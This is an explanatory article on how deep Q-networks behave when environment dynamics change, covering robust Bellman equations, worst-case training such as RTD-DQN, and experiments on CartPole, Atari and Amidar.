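# Deep Q-networks under changed dynamics: sensitivity, worst-case training and excess caution

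## What does a deep Q-network assume about how its environment behaves?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their agents learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen's pixels, outperformed earlier methods on six of them and surpassed a human expert on three.

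Those agents played the same games they trained on, which is not possible in many intended uses. For instance, engineers may train a robot in simulation and then run it on hardware whose masses, lengths and friction differ somewhat from the simulated ones. A standard DQN has no provision for such differences and can fail when the environment responds in a new way. Robust variants train against the worst of several possible environments, but often do badly under ordinary conditions as a result. Both problems concern the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next, which a DQN never represents explicitly.

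### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and distribution over starting states. At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s'. The probability of each s', given s and a, is P(s' | s, a). These probabilities make up the dynamics, or transition model. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that they depend only on the current state and action.

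A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected total is the return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The return depends on P as much as on π, so a policy has no score until someone specifies the dynamics.

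One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one, while action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Both the good and bad states lead back to the start, and only the good state gives a reward, which is 1. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes action 1 gets a return of about 4.26 from the start. If p falls to 0.1 while the states, actions and rewards stay the same, that policy's return drops to 0.47, and action 2 becomes the better choice, with a return of 4.26.

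A DQN chooses actions by their Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r + γ × (sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) × max over a' of Q*(s', a'))

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the right-hand side as an operation to apply to any table of guesses. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so repeating it leads to a single table, Q*. Q* solves the equation for the particular P in it, and a different P generally gives a different table.

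### One update of the network

Atari games have far too many states to list Q-values in a table, so a neural network with weights θ takes the state as input and predicts a Q-value for each action. Mnih and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it never estimates P. It learns from samples, as follows.

1. **Acting.** With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, and otherwise it takes a random one. In the Atari experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so early play was mostly random.
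2. **Storing.** The agent saves the transition (s, a, r, s') in a replay buffer, which held the latest million frames in those experiments.
3. **Sampling.** The algorithm draws a small batch of stored transitions at random, 32 at a time for Atari. Consecutive frames resemble each other closely, and random draws break up that correlation. They also let one experience serve in many updates.
4. **Computing the target.** For each sampled transition the algorithm computes the number that the prediction should move towards, y = r + γ max Q(s', a'), with the maximum over the actions a' available in s'. If the episode ended at s', the target is just r.
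5. **Correcting.** A gradient step changes θ slightly to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².

The Q in the target comes from the target network, a frozen copy of the first network that the algorithm updates only occasionally. Without this copy, every gradient step would also shift the target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the target network and the replay buffer as the two innovations that stabilised the 2015 version of DQN.

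Suppose a stored transition has reward 1, γ is 0.99, and the frozen copy predicts 40 and 42 for the two actions available in s'. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 42 = 42.58. If the network predicts 41 for the stored state and action, the error is 1.58 and the update raises the prediction slightly. After training, the agent can act greedily, taking the action with the highest prediction.

The transition probabilities P do not appear explicitly in the target and affect it only through the stored next state s'. For a given state and action, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the targets. Since next states occur in the buffer with the same frequencies as in the training environment, that mean approximates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation under the training environment's P. This P is the nominal model, the single set of dynamics in which the agent gathers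 its experience. The value of s' in the target also assumes the nominal model, because the network learned it from earlier targets of the same kind. A DQN therefore estimates how good each action is if the nominal model holds now and at every later step.

More exploration does not relax this assumption. Random actions add a wider range of states and actions to the buffer, but the nominal model still determines what follows each of them. Longer training at best brings the network's predictions closer to the nominal model's values.

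### CartPole

Much of the experimental work on robust DQNs uses a simulated task called CartPole. A hinge with no motor joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent must keep the pole upright by moving the cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart travels more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the step limit is reached. The limit is 200 steps in the older version and 500 in the newer one. The robust-DQN experiments in *Learning Robust Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues, 2018) and *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues,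 2019) use the 200-step limit, so the best possible score is 200.

Pole length is a convenient way to change the dynamics because it affects the motion and nothing else in the task. The program's equations of motion, in a copy hosted by the University of Leoben, show how. For a pole that is not yet rotating, the angular acceleration is

(g sin θ − (F/M) cos θ) / (l × (4/3 − (m/M) cos² θ))

where θ now stands for the pole's angle, g for gravity, F for the push, m for the pole's mass, M for the total mass and l for the length setting. Doubling l halves the acceleration. With the default settings and l = 0.5, one push to the right on a still, upright pole gives it an angular velocity of 0.29 radians per second to the left after one step of 0.02 seconds. With l = 1 the figure is 0.15, while the cart's own velocity comes out the same in both cases. The same state and the same push now lead to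 a different next state, which is all that a change in dynamics means. CartPole has no randomness after the starting position, so P puts all its probability on one next state, and a new length moves that state.

The pole's length is not part of the reward, the list of actions or the four state variables, so an experimenter can train a network at one length, change that one number and run the same network again. Mankowitz and colleagues trained at 0.5 metres and tested at lengths up to 5 metres, while Derman and colleagues trained at 0.75 metres. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) reports training on lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 metres, with separate tests inside that range, below it (0.06 to 0.12) and above it (0.92 to 1.32). A comment in the code describes the default setting of 0.5 as "actually half the pole's length", so a published length of 0.5 metres may describe a pole one metre long.

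CartPole is also an easy task, so success on it is modest evidence. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) cites earlier work in which standard algorithms coped well with changed CartPole dynamics without any information about the change. However, experiments in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that strategies carry over less well when pole lengths differ greatly.

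### Meanings of misspecification

Derman and colleagues use "model misspecification" to mean any perturbation of the system's dynamics. By this definition, a DQN trained to balance a pole of one length faces model misspecification when it has to balance a pole of another length, however good its network is.

Model misspecification can also mean a weakness in the learner. In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang (2023) use the term for the gap between the truth and the best approximation within the chosen class of functions. A network may be too small, or its input features too crude, to represent the correct Q-values. Mankowitz and colleagues use the term for both problems, but their CartPole experiments show how to tell them apart. They first gave an agent a policy whose odds of pushing left or right had to be the same in every state. It failed at every pole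 length, including the one it had trained on. Richer features can fix that kind of failure but cannot by themselves fix a mismatch in dynamics, because even a perfect network trained on the nominal model's data would learn the nominal model's values.

Robustness to disturbed observations is different from robustness to changed dynamics. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of test environments, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish disturbances to what the agent observes, to the action it carries out and to the environment itself. If an observation is disturbed, the agent might read the pole's lean as four degrees when it is two, but the physics is unchanged. A disturbed action is closer to changed dynamics, because the agent chooses one push, a different push takes place, and the next state differs from the one that usually follows that choice. *Fuz-RL* (2026) tests all three kinds of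 disturbance separately, and its changes to the dynamics include random noise on the pole length.

Results about disturbed observations may not hold for changed dynamics. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that when observations are disturbed, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one, provided the disturbance never changes which action is right. This kind of robustness therefore need not reduce reward under normal conditions. The guarantee does not cover changed dynamics. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, the agent sees everything correctly, but the best action still reverses when p changes.

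### The uncertainty set and the max-min objective

Preparing an agent for dynamics other than the nominal model requires specifying which dynamics are possible. These form the uncertainty set, written U below. The set can be a short list of models. For CartPole, Mankowitz and colleagues sampled five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres and put each into the equations of motion to get five transition models. Derman and colleagues sampled fifteen lengths around their nominal 0.75. The set can also contain every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. In the experiments of Mankowitz and colleagues, the agent still moved only under the nominal model during training. The alternative models affected training through the target, which a robust DQN computes using the worst model in the set.

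The usual aim is to find the policy whose worst return over the set is as high as possible. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this standard objective, which in the notation above is

max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) )

One can read the formula as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the model in U that gives that policy its lowest average return. If that return is 150, the policy earns at least 150 on average under every model in U. The formula gives no guarantee for dynamics outside U.

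Grand-Clément's example also shows how much return an agent can lose by securing such a guarantee. Let U contain two models, p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 both have a worst-case return of 0.47. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start reaches the good state half the time under either model, for a return of 2.37. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the coin toss is the max-min choice. Compared with the best policy for p = 0.9, it loses almost 1.9 of return under that model but avoids a drop to 0.47 when p is 0.1. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the second model is, but the max-min objective does not weight models by likelihood.

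Researchers call standard DQN sensitive and robust DQN conservative. A sensitive agent loses much of its reward when the dynamics move away from the nominal model. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that a policy optimal for the nominal parameters "might be highly sensitive to even small perturbations". A conservative agent gives up reward under likely dynamics to guard against unlikely or impossible ones, and Derman and colleagues describe the robust DQN in their comparisons as "overly conservative". These labels describe how agents have behaved in tests and don't follow from the definitions of the two methods alone. A standard DQN that has learned the best action in every state remains optimal under any change that leaves those actions best. A robust DQN is the same as a standard DQN if its uncertainty set contains only the nominal model.

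## Why does a standard DQN fail when the dynamics change?

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.3. The risky action leads with probability p to a state with reward 1, and otherwise to a state with reward 0. Changing p changes the dynamics but not the rewards.

Ignoring discounting, a DQN trained at p = 0.9 learns to predict 0.9 for the risky action and 0.3 for the safe one, so it takes the risky action. If p is 0.1 at deployment, it still takes the risky action and gets 0.1 on average, 0.2 less than the safe action would give. A DQN trained at p = 0.1 predicts 0.1 for the risky action, so it takes the safe one. Deployed at p = 0.9, it gets 0.3, which is 0.6 less than the risky action would average. Both networks learned the right values for their nominal model, but after the change in p those values lead the first to take too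 much risk and the second to be too cautious.

Wrongly playing safe loses more reward here than wrongly taking the risk. It is also harder to notice, because an agent that always plays safe never has a bad result. The size of the change in p matters less than whether p crosses 0.3, where the best action switches. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the network's prediction is off by 0.5 but its choice is still right. If p drops from 0.35 to 0.25, the choice becomes wrong, though it loses only 0.05 in expected reward.

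A single trained agent can show both faults. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) tested a DQN that lands a spacecraft, using *CARL*, their library of standard tasks with adjustable physical parameters. They drew 100 training gravities from a bell curve centred on that of Mars (3.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.45), then tested the agent under the gravity of other planets. It crashed more often on planets with much stronger gravity. On Pluto, where gravity is weaker than almost anything in training, it crashed least often, but fewer landings scored as highly as those on Mars and the Moon. Benjamins and colleagues think it probably wasted fuel preparing for a harder landing, though this is a guess to explain the scores. The test also favoured the agent, since it had trained on a range of gravities rather than a single nominal model.

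### How much can a small change cost?

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, show that Q-learning, the table-based method that DQN extends, can settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one when it learns from a misspecified model. However, the loss in performance is bounded if rewards are bounded and the change in dynamics is small.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, so no state is worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ). The total variation distance measures how much the dynamics change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new dynamics give to any set of next states. Suppose this distance is at most d for every state and action, and the agent's policy stays fixed.

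First let the new dynamics govern only the first transition. They can shift a probability of at most d from good next states to bad ones, and a good and a bad state differ in value by at most Rmax/(1 − γ). After discounting by one step, the loss is at most γ × d × Rmax/(1 − γ). Now let the new dynamics govern the second transition too. The extra loss has the same limit, discounted by one more factor of γ. Continuing in this way gives a series 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so that

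loss ≤ γ × d × Rmax / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how much value each transition can affect, and the other from the number of transitions. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and d = 0.01, the bound is 99, out of a possible 100. This bound is for one policy under two sets of dynamics. The policy's shortfall against the best policy for the new dynamics can in principle be twice as large, because the best policy may also gain from the change.

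A change of one percentage point cannot really do quite so much harm. Take an agent that earns 1 per step and is therefore worth 100. The new dynamics add a 1% chance per step of permanent failure, after which it earns nothing. Its value v now satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v, which gives about 50. The agent loses half its value and not 99% of it, because it can fail only once, whereas the derivation above lets every transition do its full damage. Counting only the first point at which the old and new dynamics lead to different states gives a tighter limit:

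loss ≤ γ × d × Rmax / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd))

With the same numbers, this is 49.75, exactly what the agent in the example loses. So permanent failure is the worst that a change of this size can do to a fixed policy, though the loss is still severe.

Neither formula helps with CartPole. The cart and pole move without any randomness, so even a slightly longer pole leaves the old and new dynamics with no next state in common. The total variation distance d is then 1, its maximum, however close the old and new next states are, and the first formula gives a useless limit of 9,900. Finding out how much a DQN loses in a task like this requires experiments.

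### CartPole with a weaker push or a different pole

Mankowitz and colleagues had already found that Double DQN, a variant meant to reduce overestimated values, was brittle on CartPole. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) tested plain DQN more recently in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They trained agents on standard CartPole with a limit of 500 steps, then evaluated them after changing the strength of the push, the length of the pole or the chance that a random push replaces the chosen one. Each score is an average over 20 episodes for each of three training runs, a small sample.

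With pushes 40 to 80% weaker than in training, DQN scored below about 260 out of 500. Weaker pushes make the task harder for any agent, so this score alone does not show how much of the loss was avoidable. Ghosh and colleagues built a robust agent that gathered its experience in the same nominal environment but learned to guard against worse dynamics. It scored between 150 and 400 over the same range, and about 1.5 to 3 times as much as DQN when pushes were at least 60% weaker. An agent could therefore learn a policy that held up better without training on weak pushes.

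Worst-case training does not account for the whole difference, however. The same comparison included GOLF, another value-learning method with no robustness in its objective. GOLF and a variant of it mostly scored between 60 and 380. When the push was 40 to 50% weaker, the robust agent typically beat them by only 5 to 15%, so much of DQN's shortfall at these moderate changes must come from something other than the lack of worst-case training.

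Changes in pole length lowered scores less. At lengths from a quarter to twice the training length, the best non-robust agent averaged between about 330 and 480, while the robust agent stayed near 500. The best non-robust agent scored slightly below the maximum even with the pole length it had trained on, so some of the gap may reflect incomplete learning rather than sensitivity to the change.

Part of the drop in performance would affect any policy that depends only on the current state. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, give the example of an unmanned ground vehicle whose mass varies with its cargo. A loaded and an empty vehicle can have the same position and speed but need different commands. In *Contextualize Me* (2022), Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues prove more generally that if two versions of an environment share a state in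 which the best actions differ, no policy that depends only on the state can be optimal in both, however long it is trained.

They also looked for such a loss on CartPole with C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards rather than only their average. They sampled 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, then trained a specialist on each length and one general agent on all of them, without giving the general agent the length as an input. The general agent scored at least 30 points less on average than the specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. This may be due to the missing pole length or to the greater difficulty of learning 64 versions at once. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* also reports "notable difficulty" on CartPole, both for agents trained on each version separately and for agents trained on many. These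 results are less encouraging than the earlier work, in which standard algorithms performed well under changed CartPole dynamics.

The effect also depends on which parameter changes. Benjamins and colleagues trained a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, to swing up a pendulum and then varied one setting at a time. The agent did equally well with different starting angles and speeds but was brittle to changes in gravity, length, the time between actions and the maximum speed. In another experiment, they varied gravity and length together, and an agent with no information about either did much better than they had expected from other pairs of settings. They suspect the two effects cancel. In CartPole's equations of motion, too, doubling both gravity and length leaves gravity's effect on the pole's rotation unchanged, so a large change in the settings may cause a smaller change in the dynamics.

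### Policies that tie in training

DQN and GOLF learned from the same rewards in the same environment, but one held up better than the other under a weak push. One possible reason is that CartPole's score has a ceiling. A policy that keeps the pole within one degree of vertical earns 1 per step until the step limit, and so does a policy that lets the pole swing out to 11 degrees and back, because the episode ends only at 12. The two policies have equal value, so the DQN target doesn't favour the steadier one. Which one the network learns depends on its random starting weights, the order of its experience and small errors in its predictions.

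Exploration does not break the tie. Random pushes during training would sometimes topple a pole that is already leaning far over. But the target is computed as if the agent chose greedily from the next state on, so the risk from later random pushes does not lower the value of the careless policy.

A change in dynamics can make one of the two policies fail while the other still works. The equations of motion show that a motionless pole swings back when pushed only if the tangent of its angle is less than F/(Mg), where F is the push, M the total mass and g gravity. That angle is about 43 degrees with the default settings, far outside the permitted range, but only about 10.5 degrees when the push is a fifth of its normal strength. A pole at rest at 11 degrees then cannot be recovered, while the policy that stays within one degree remains well inside the limit. The condition does not depend on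 the pole's length, which may be one reason why changes in length hurt performance less than weaker pushes in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it in those experiments. A direct test would train many DQNs to the same perfect score, record how far each lets the pole lean, and check whether the amount of lean predicts their scores under a weak push.

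Ties can also arise between the cues that an agent uses. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching either the ball or the opponent. Both methods win points under the original dynamics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle and did worse when the experimenters hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Those agents learned with other algorithms, so it is an inference that a DQN would learn the same shortcut.

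In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues showed that DQN agents do badly in harder modes of their training games, but an agent may score lower in a harder mode simply because it is harder. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and several other algorithms on altered Atari games, mostly using changes that make a game easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars have stopped.

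About 130 people played 15 of the games, first in their original form and then with one change to each. Their scores rose in 13 games, dipped slightly in one and fell clearly in one. The trained agents did much worse on most of the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and DQN and the others lost more overall. Added difficulty can't explain the agents' drop in games where people scored higher after the change.

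Some of these changes affect only the colours on the screen, so the overall drop reflects changes in appearance as well as in dynamics. A comparison using agents trained with an algorithm called PPO, rather than DQN, partly separates the two. These agents received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels. They were largely unaffected by new colours but still lost much of their performance in most games with altered play.

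### States that the network has never seen

Changed dynamics also take the agent to states it rarely or never reached in training. For example, a spacecraft that falls faster than it did in training reaches unfamiliar combinations of height and speed. The replay buffer holds few or no transitions from these states, so training has done little or nothing to correct the network's value estimates for them. The agent still takes the action with the highest estimated value, and if that action is poor, it may lead to a state even less like those seen in training.

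Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens in unfamiliar states. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns rewards by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their agent was an improved DQN that included the Double DQN correction, and it trained for about 50 million actions, until its rewards levelled off. They wrote their own copy of the game, which let them begin an episode in a state that could never have occurred in training. They made five kinds of change:

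- removing one to four enemies
- shifting one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a line segment
- marking one to four segments as already covered
- starting the player in a random place

Small changes to the game greatly reduced the agent's reward. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the reward to about a tenth, even though the change left the player closer to finishing the level. Covered segments and random starting positions did the most harm. In those cases the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments.

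To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each of them. These agents reached 90% of the original agent's normal reward with random starting places and 77% with covered segments, so both versions were quite playable for a network of this kind. The agent trained without enemies reached only 14%, so low scores in that condition are harder to interpret.

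Two measurements connect the failures to unfamiliarity. The first compares the value the network predicted for a state with the reward the agent then collected. In the normal game, the errors were small and fell evenly on both sides of zero. In the altered games, the network consistently overestimated the reward, and rewards were lowest in the conditions where it overestimated most. The second measurement compares states by the activity in the network's last layer, which serves as its internal summary of the screen. By this measure, the states that led to the worst play were the furthest from those in the training data. Both findings are correlations, but they come from measurements inside a DQN, which the other experiments don't include.

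Witty and colleagues changed the starting state in these tests but not the dynamics. Their results show that a DQN can fail in unfamiliar states even when its nominal model is still correct. New dynamics would very plausibly produce such states, but it is unknown how much of the loss in a test like the one with weaker pushes comes from unfamiliar states.

This distinction affects which remedy works. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions saw a wider range of states, and they collected almost twice as much reward from the altered starts. Training for longer raised the score in the normal game but slightly reduced performance from the altered starts. In a separate experiment, the researchers did change the rules, by giving the enemies a new way of moving, and retrained part of each network. The agents with more random starts had no consistent advantage in that experiment.

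### Small errors and greedy choices

An error in a predicted value does harm only if it changes which action the network ranks highest. In CartPole, the two pushes are often close in value, because the agent can usually undo one bad push with the next. Suppose their true values are 90 and 89.5. The agent still chooses correctly if the network overestimates both by 10, but it chooses the worse push if the network overestimates that push alone by 1, an error of just over 1%.

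During training, the agent tends to correct such mistakes because it tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than predicted, and lowers its prediction in the next updates. A deployed agent with fixed weights can't make this correction, so it repeats the mistake whenever it meets the same state. New dynamics may also narrow or reverse the gap between the actions' values, so that an error too small to matter in the nominal model now determines which action the agent chooses.

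The target also adds bias because it uses the highest of several imperfect predictions, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) reports persistent overestimation by both DQN and Double DQN in six variants of CartPole, with ten training runs each. Each variant halved or doubled gravity, the cart's mass or the pole's mass. The agents trained from scratch in every variant, so the experiment shows that the errors can be present before the dynamics change, but it does not test how a trained agent copes with a change.

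An agent that overestimates its actions' values can still choose the best action if the network overrates them all equally. In the Amidar experiments, overestimation and poor play occurred together, which is stronger evidence of wrong choices, but an unfamiliar state could have caused both. The DQN probably fails partly because it ranks a worse action above the best one, but this has not been measured directly. In CartPole, one could measure it by computing the best push under the new dynamics for each state the agent visits and counting how often the network ranks the other push higher.

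## How does a robust DQN train against the worst of several simulators?

The equation behind the robust DQN's worst-case target predates DQN by about a decade. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, arrived at it independently for problems small enough to solve with a table. They were concerned that small errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data can ruin a policy.

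### The robust Bellman equation

The robust Bellman equation computes the average value of the next state under every model in the uncertainty set U and keeps the lowest:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × min over P in U of ( sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) × max over a' of Q(s', a') )

The maximum stands inside the minimum because the agent observes the next state before it chooses its next action.

As with the ordinary Bellman equation, one solves it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly to a table of guesses. This converges despite the minimum, even though the worst model for one table need not be the worst for another. To prove this, Iyengar considers two tables A and B whose entries differ by at most e.

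1. In every next state, the values of the best actions in A and B differ by at most e. Under any single model, the two averages therefore also differ by at most e.
2. Take the model that gives B its lowest average. Under that model, A's average is at most e higher.
3. A's own lowest average cannot exceed its average under that model, so it too is at most e above B's lowest.
4. Swapping A and B gives the same limit in the other direction. After discounting, the new tables differ by at most γ × e.

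The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated application approaches it from any starting table. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 460 applications with γ = 0.99 and 44 with γ = 0.9. The argument works for any collection of models, including a short list of simulators. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) assumes this convergence and studies how much data it takes to estimate the set.

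The equation picks the worst model separately for each state and action, an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity. Suppose the pole in CartPole leans slightly to the right. A push to the right turns it back towards vertical, but a long pole turns more slowly than a short one, so the longest pole probably gives the worst next state. A push to the left tips the pole further over, and a short pole falls faster, so the shortest pole is probably the worst. The equation therefore uses a different length for each push, although a real pole has only one length.

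Choosing the worst model separately for each action also removes the benefit of tossing a coin in Grand-Clément's three-state example. The worst model has p = 0.1 for action 1 and p = 0.9 for action 2, so each action, and any mixture of the two, is worth 0.47. This agrees with Iyengar's proof that an agent can do equally well without randomising if the set is rectangular. An agent that learns from this equation therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss, even though it earns 2.37 when both actions must share the same p.

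These guarantees apply when the values are stored in a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the robust right-hand side as a drop-in replacement for the standard target, but a neural network only approximates each new table, and the errors can build up. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) bounds the effect of these errors for a closely related equation. If each update is off by at most δ in any state, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)² in the long run. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 198, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1 because no policy can earn more than 100. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8 and the maximum return is 10. The evidence for robust DQNs therefore comes mainly from experiments.

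### One update of RTD-DQN

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017), in *Deep Robust Kalman Filter*, applied the robust equation to a DQN. They call the algorithm RTD-DQN, for robust temporal difference DQN. The temporal difference is the gap between a target and the network's prediction. RTD-DQN changes two of the steps in a standard DQN update:

1. **Storing.** For the same starting state and action, the algorithm also queries each alternative model for its next state. The replay buffer stores these alternative next states with the nominal transition.
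2. **Computing the target.** The target network predicts the value of the best action in every possible next state. The algorithm takes the lowest of these values, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward.

If each model i gives a single next state s'ᵢ, as in CartPole, the target is

y = r + γ × min over i of ( max over a' of Q(s'ᵢ, a') )

For models with randomness, the algorithm first averages over each model's next states and then takes the minimum.

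Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The best action is worth 95 in the nominal model's next state, and 90 and 60 in the next states of two alternative models. The standard target is 1 + 0.99 × 95 = 95.05. With all three models in the uncertainty set, the robust target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. The agent still moves to the state worth 95 and continues from there. The values 95 and 90 don't affect the robust target as long as they stay above 60.

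A lower target matters only if it changes which action ranks highest. Suppose a second action leads to next states worth 80, 78 and 76 under the same three models. Its standard target is 80.2, which is lower than the first action's, so a standard DQN learns to prefer the first action. Its robust target is 76.24, compared with 60.4 for the first action, so a robust DQN learns to prefer the second.

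The value of 60 is itself pessimistic, because the network learned it from earlier robust targets. If one alternative ends the episode immediately, its next state has a value of zero, so the target equals the reward alone, however good the other next states are.

The minimum also depends on predictions for states that the agent may never have visited, since the agent moves only under the nominal model. In the Amidar experiments of Witty and colleagues, a DQN consistently overestimated its rewards from unfamiliar states. If the network valued the worst next state at 96 instead of 60, the minimum would be 90 and the target 90.1, so the agent would miss most of the danger. The risk is probably small in CartPole, where a 0.02-second step with a different pole leads to a state close to the nominal one. It could be larger in tasks where one step can change the state more.

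### The cost of querying every model

RTD-DQN needs a simulator that can start from any state the agent reaches and compute the next step under every alternative model. This is easy in CartPole because a program can compute each next state from the equations of motion. With a physical robot, engineers would have to restore the same position and speed, fit a different part and repeat the action for every transition. Even in simulation, five alternatives require five extra simulator steps and five extra stored states per transition, and the target network has to evaluate all of them whenever the transition is sampled in a batch.

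More nominal experience cannot replace these queries. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a nominal next state generally gives a biased estimate of the robust target. In the example above, every nominal sample gives 95.05, so averaging more of them gets no closer to 60.4. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the uncertainty set must be known beforehand, and that storing it takes a lot of memory when there are many states and actions. However, both papers propose algorithms that need only nominal samples when the set has a suitable mathematical form, such as all dynamics within some distance of the nominal model.

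### The 2017 CartPole test

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor tested RTD-DQN on CartPole with uncertain pole length and cart mass, which had nominal values of 0.5 metres and 1.5 kilograms. At the start of each episode, they built the uncertainty set by drawing five pole lengths between 0.2 and 1.4 metres and five cart masses between 0.1 and 7 kilograms. They do not specify whether this gave five models or all 25 combinations. The baseline was Double DQN, which used the standard target and trained only on the nominal values.

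Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 20 units. The agents trained for 700 episodes and then played 500 test episodes, still taking a random action one time in ten. An episode counted as a success if it scored above 195 out of 200.

Double DQN did well at the settings it had trained on and poorly at more extreme ones. RTD-DQN also scored highly at other settings that its uncertainty set covered. Besides its worst-case target, RTD-DQN had the advantage of more varied models. Over 700 episodes, its updates drew on up to 3,500 different pole lengths, while Double DQN's used one. An agent with ordinary targets and the same variety of models would have shown how much the minimum itself contributed. The spread in the published scores comes from test episodes with a trained network, not from repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much the outcome depended on luck in training.

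Two details of the set-up made the training less pessimistic than the term "worst case" implies. The longest of five random draws between 0.2 and 1.4 metres averages 1.2 metres, and the shortest averages 0.4. The network's prediction settles near the mean of its targets, so it reflects the typical worst of five draws more than the extremes of the range. The discount factor was also only 0.9, which capped the value of any state at 10 and gave a reward 20 steps ahead 12% of the weight of an immediate one. At 50 steps per second, the agents planned mainly for the next half-second, so a danger that took longer to develop would hardly have affected their choices.

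### Deep-RoK and uncertain weights

RTD-DQN keeps a single estimate of each network weight. The second algorithm in the same paper, Deep-RoK, also keeps track of how uncertain those estimates are. It uses the same robust target but replaces the gradient step with an extended Kalman filter, a technique that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the network's weights, and each robust target y serves as a noisy measurement of what the network should predict. The update is

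θ ← θ + K × (y − Q(s, a)), with K = Σg / (gᵀΣg + n)

The matrix Σ holds the uncertainty of the weights, g is the rate at which the prediction changes with each weight, and n is the assumed noise in the targets. A weight changes more if it is uncertain and strongly affects the prediction. All the weights change less if the assumed noise is high.

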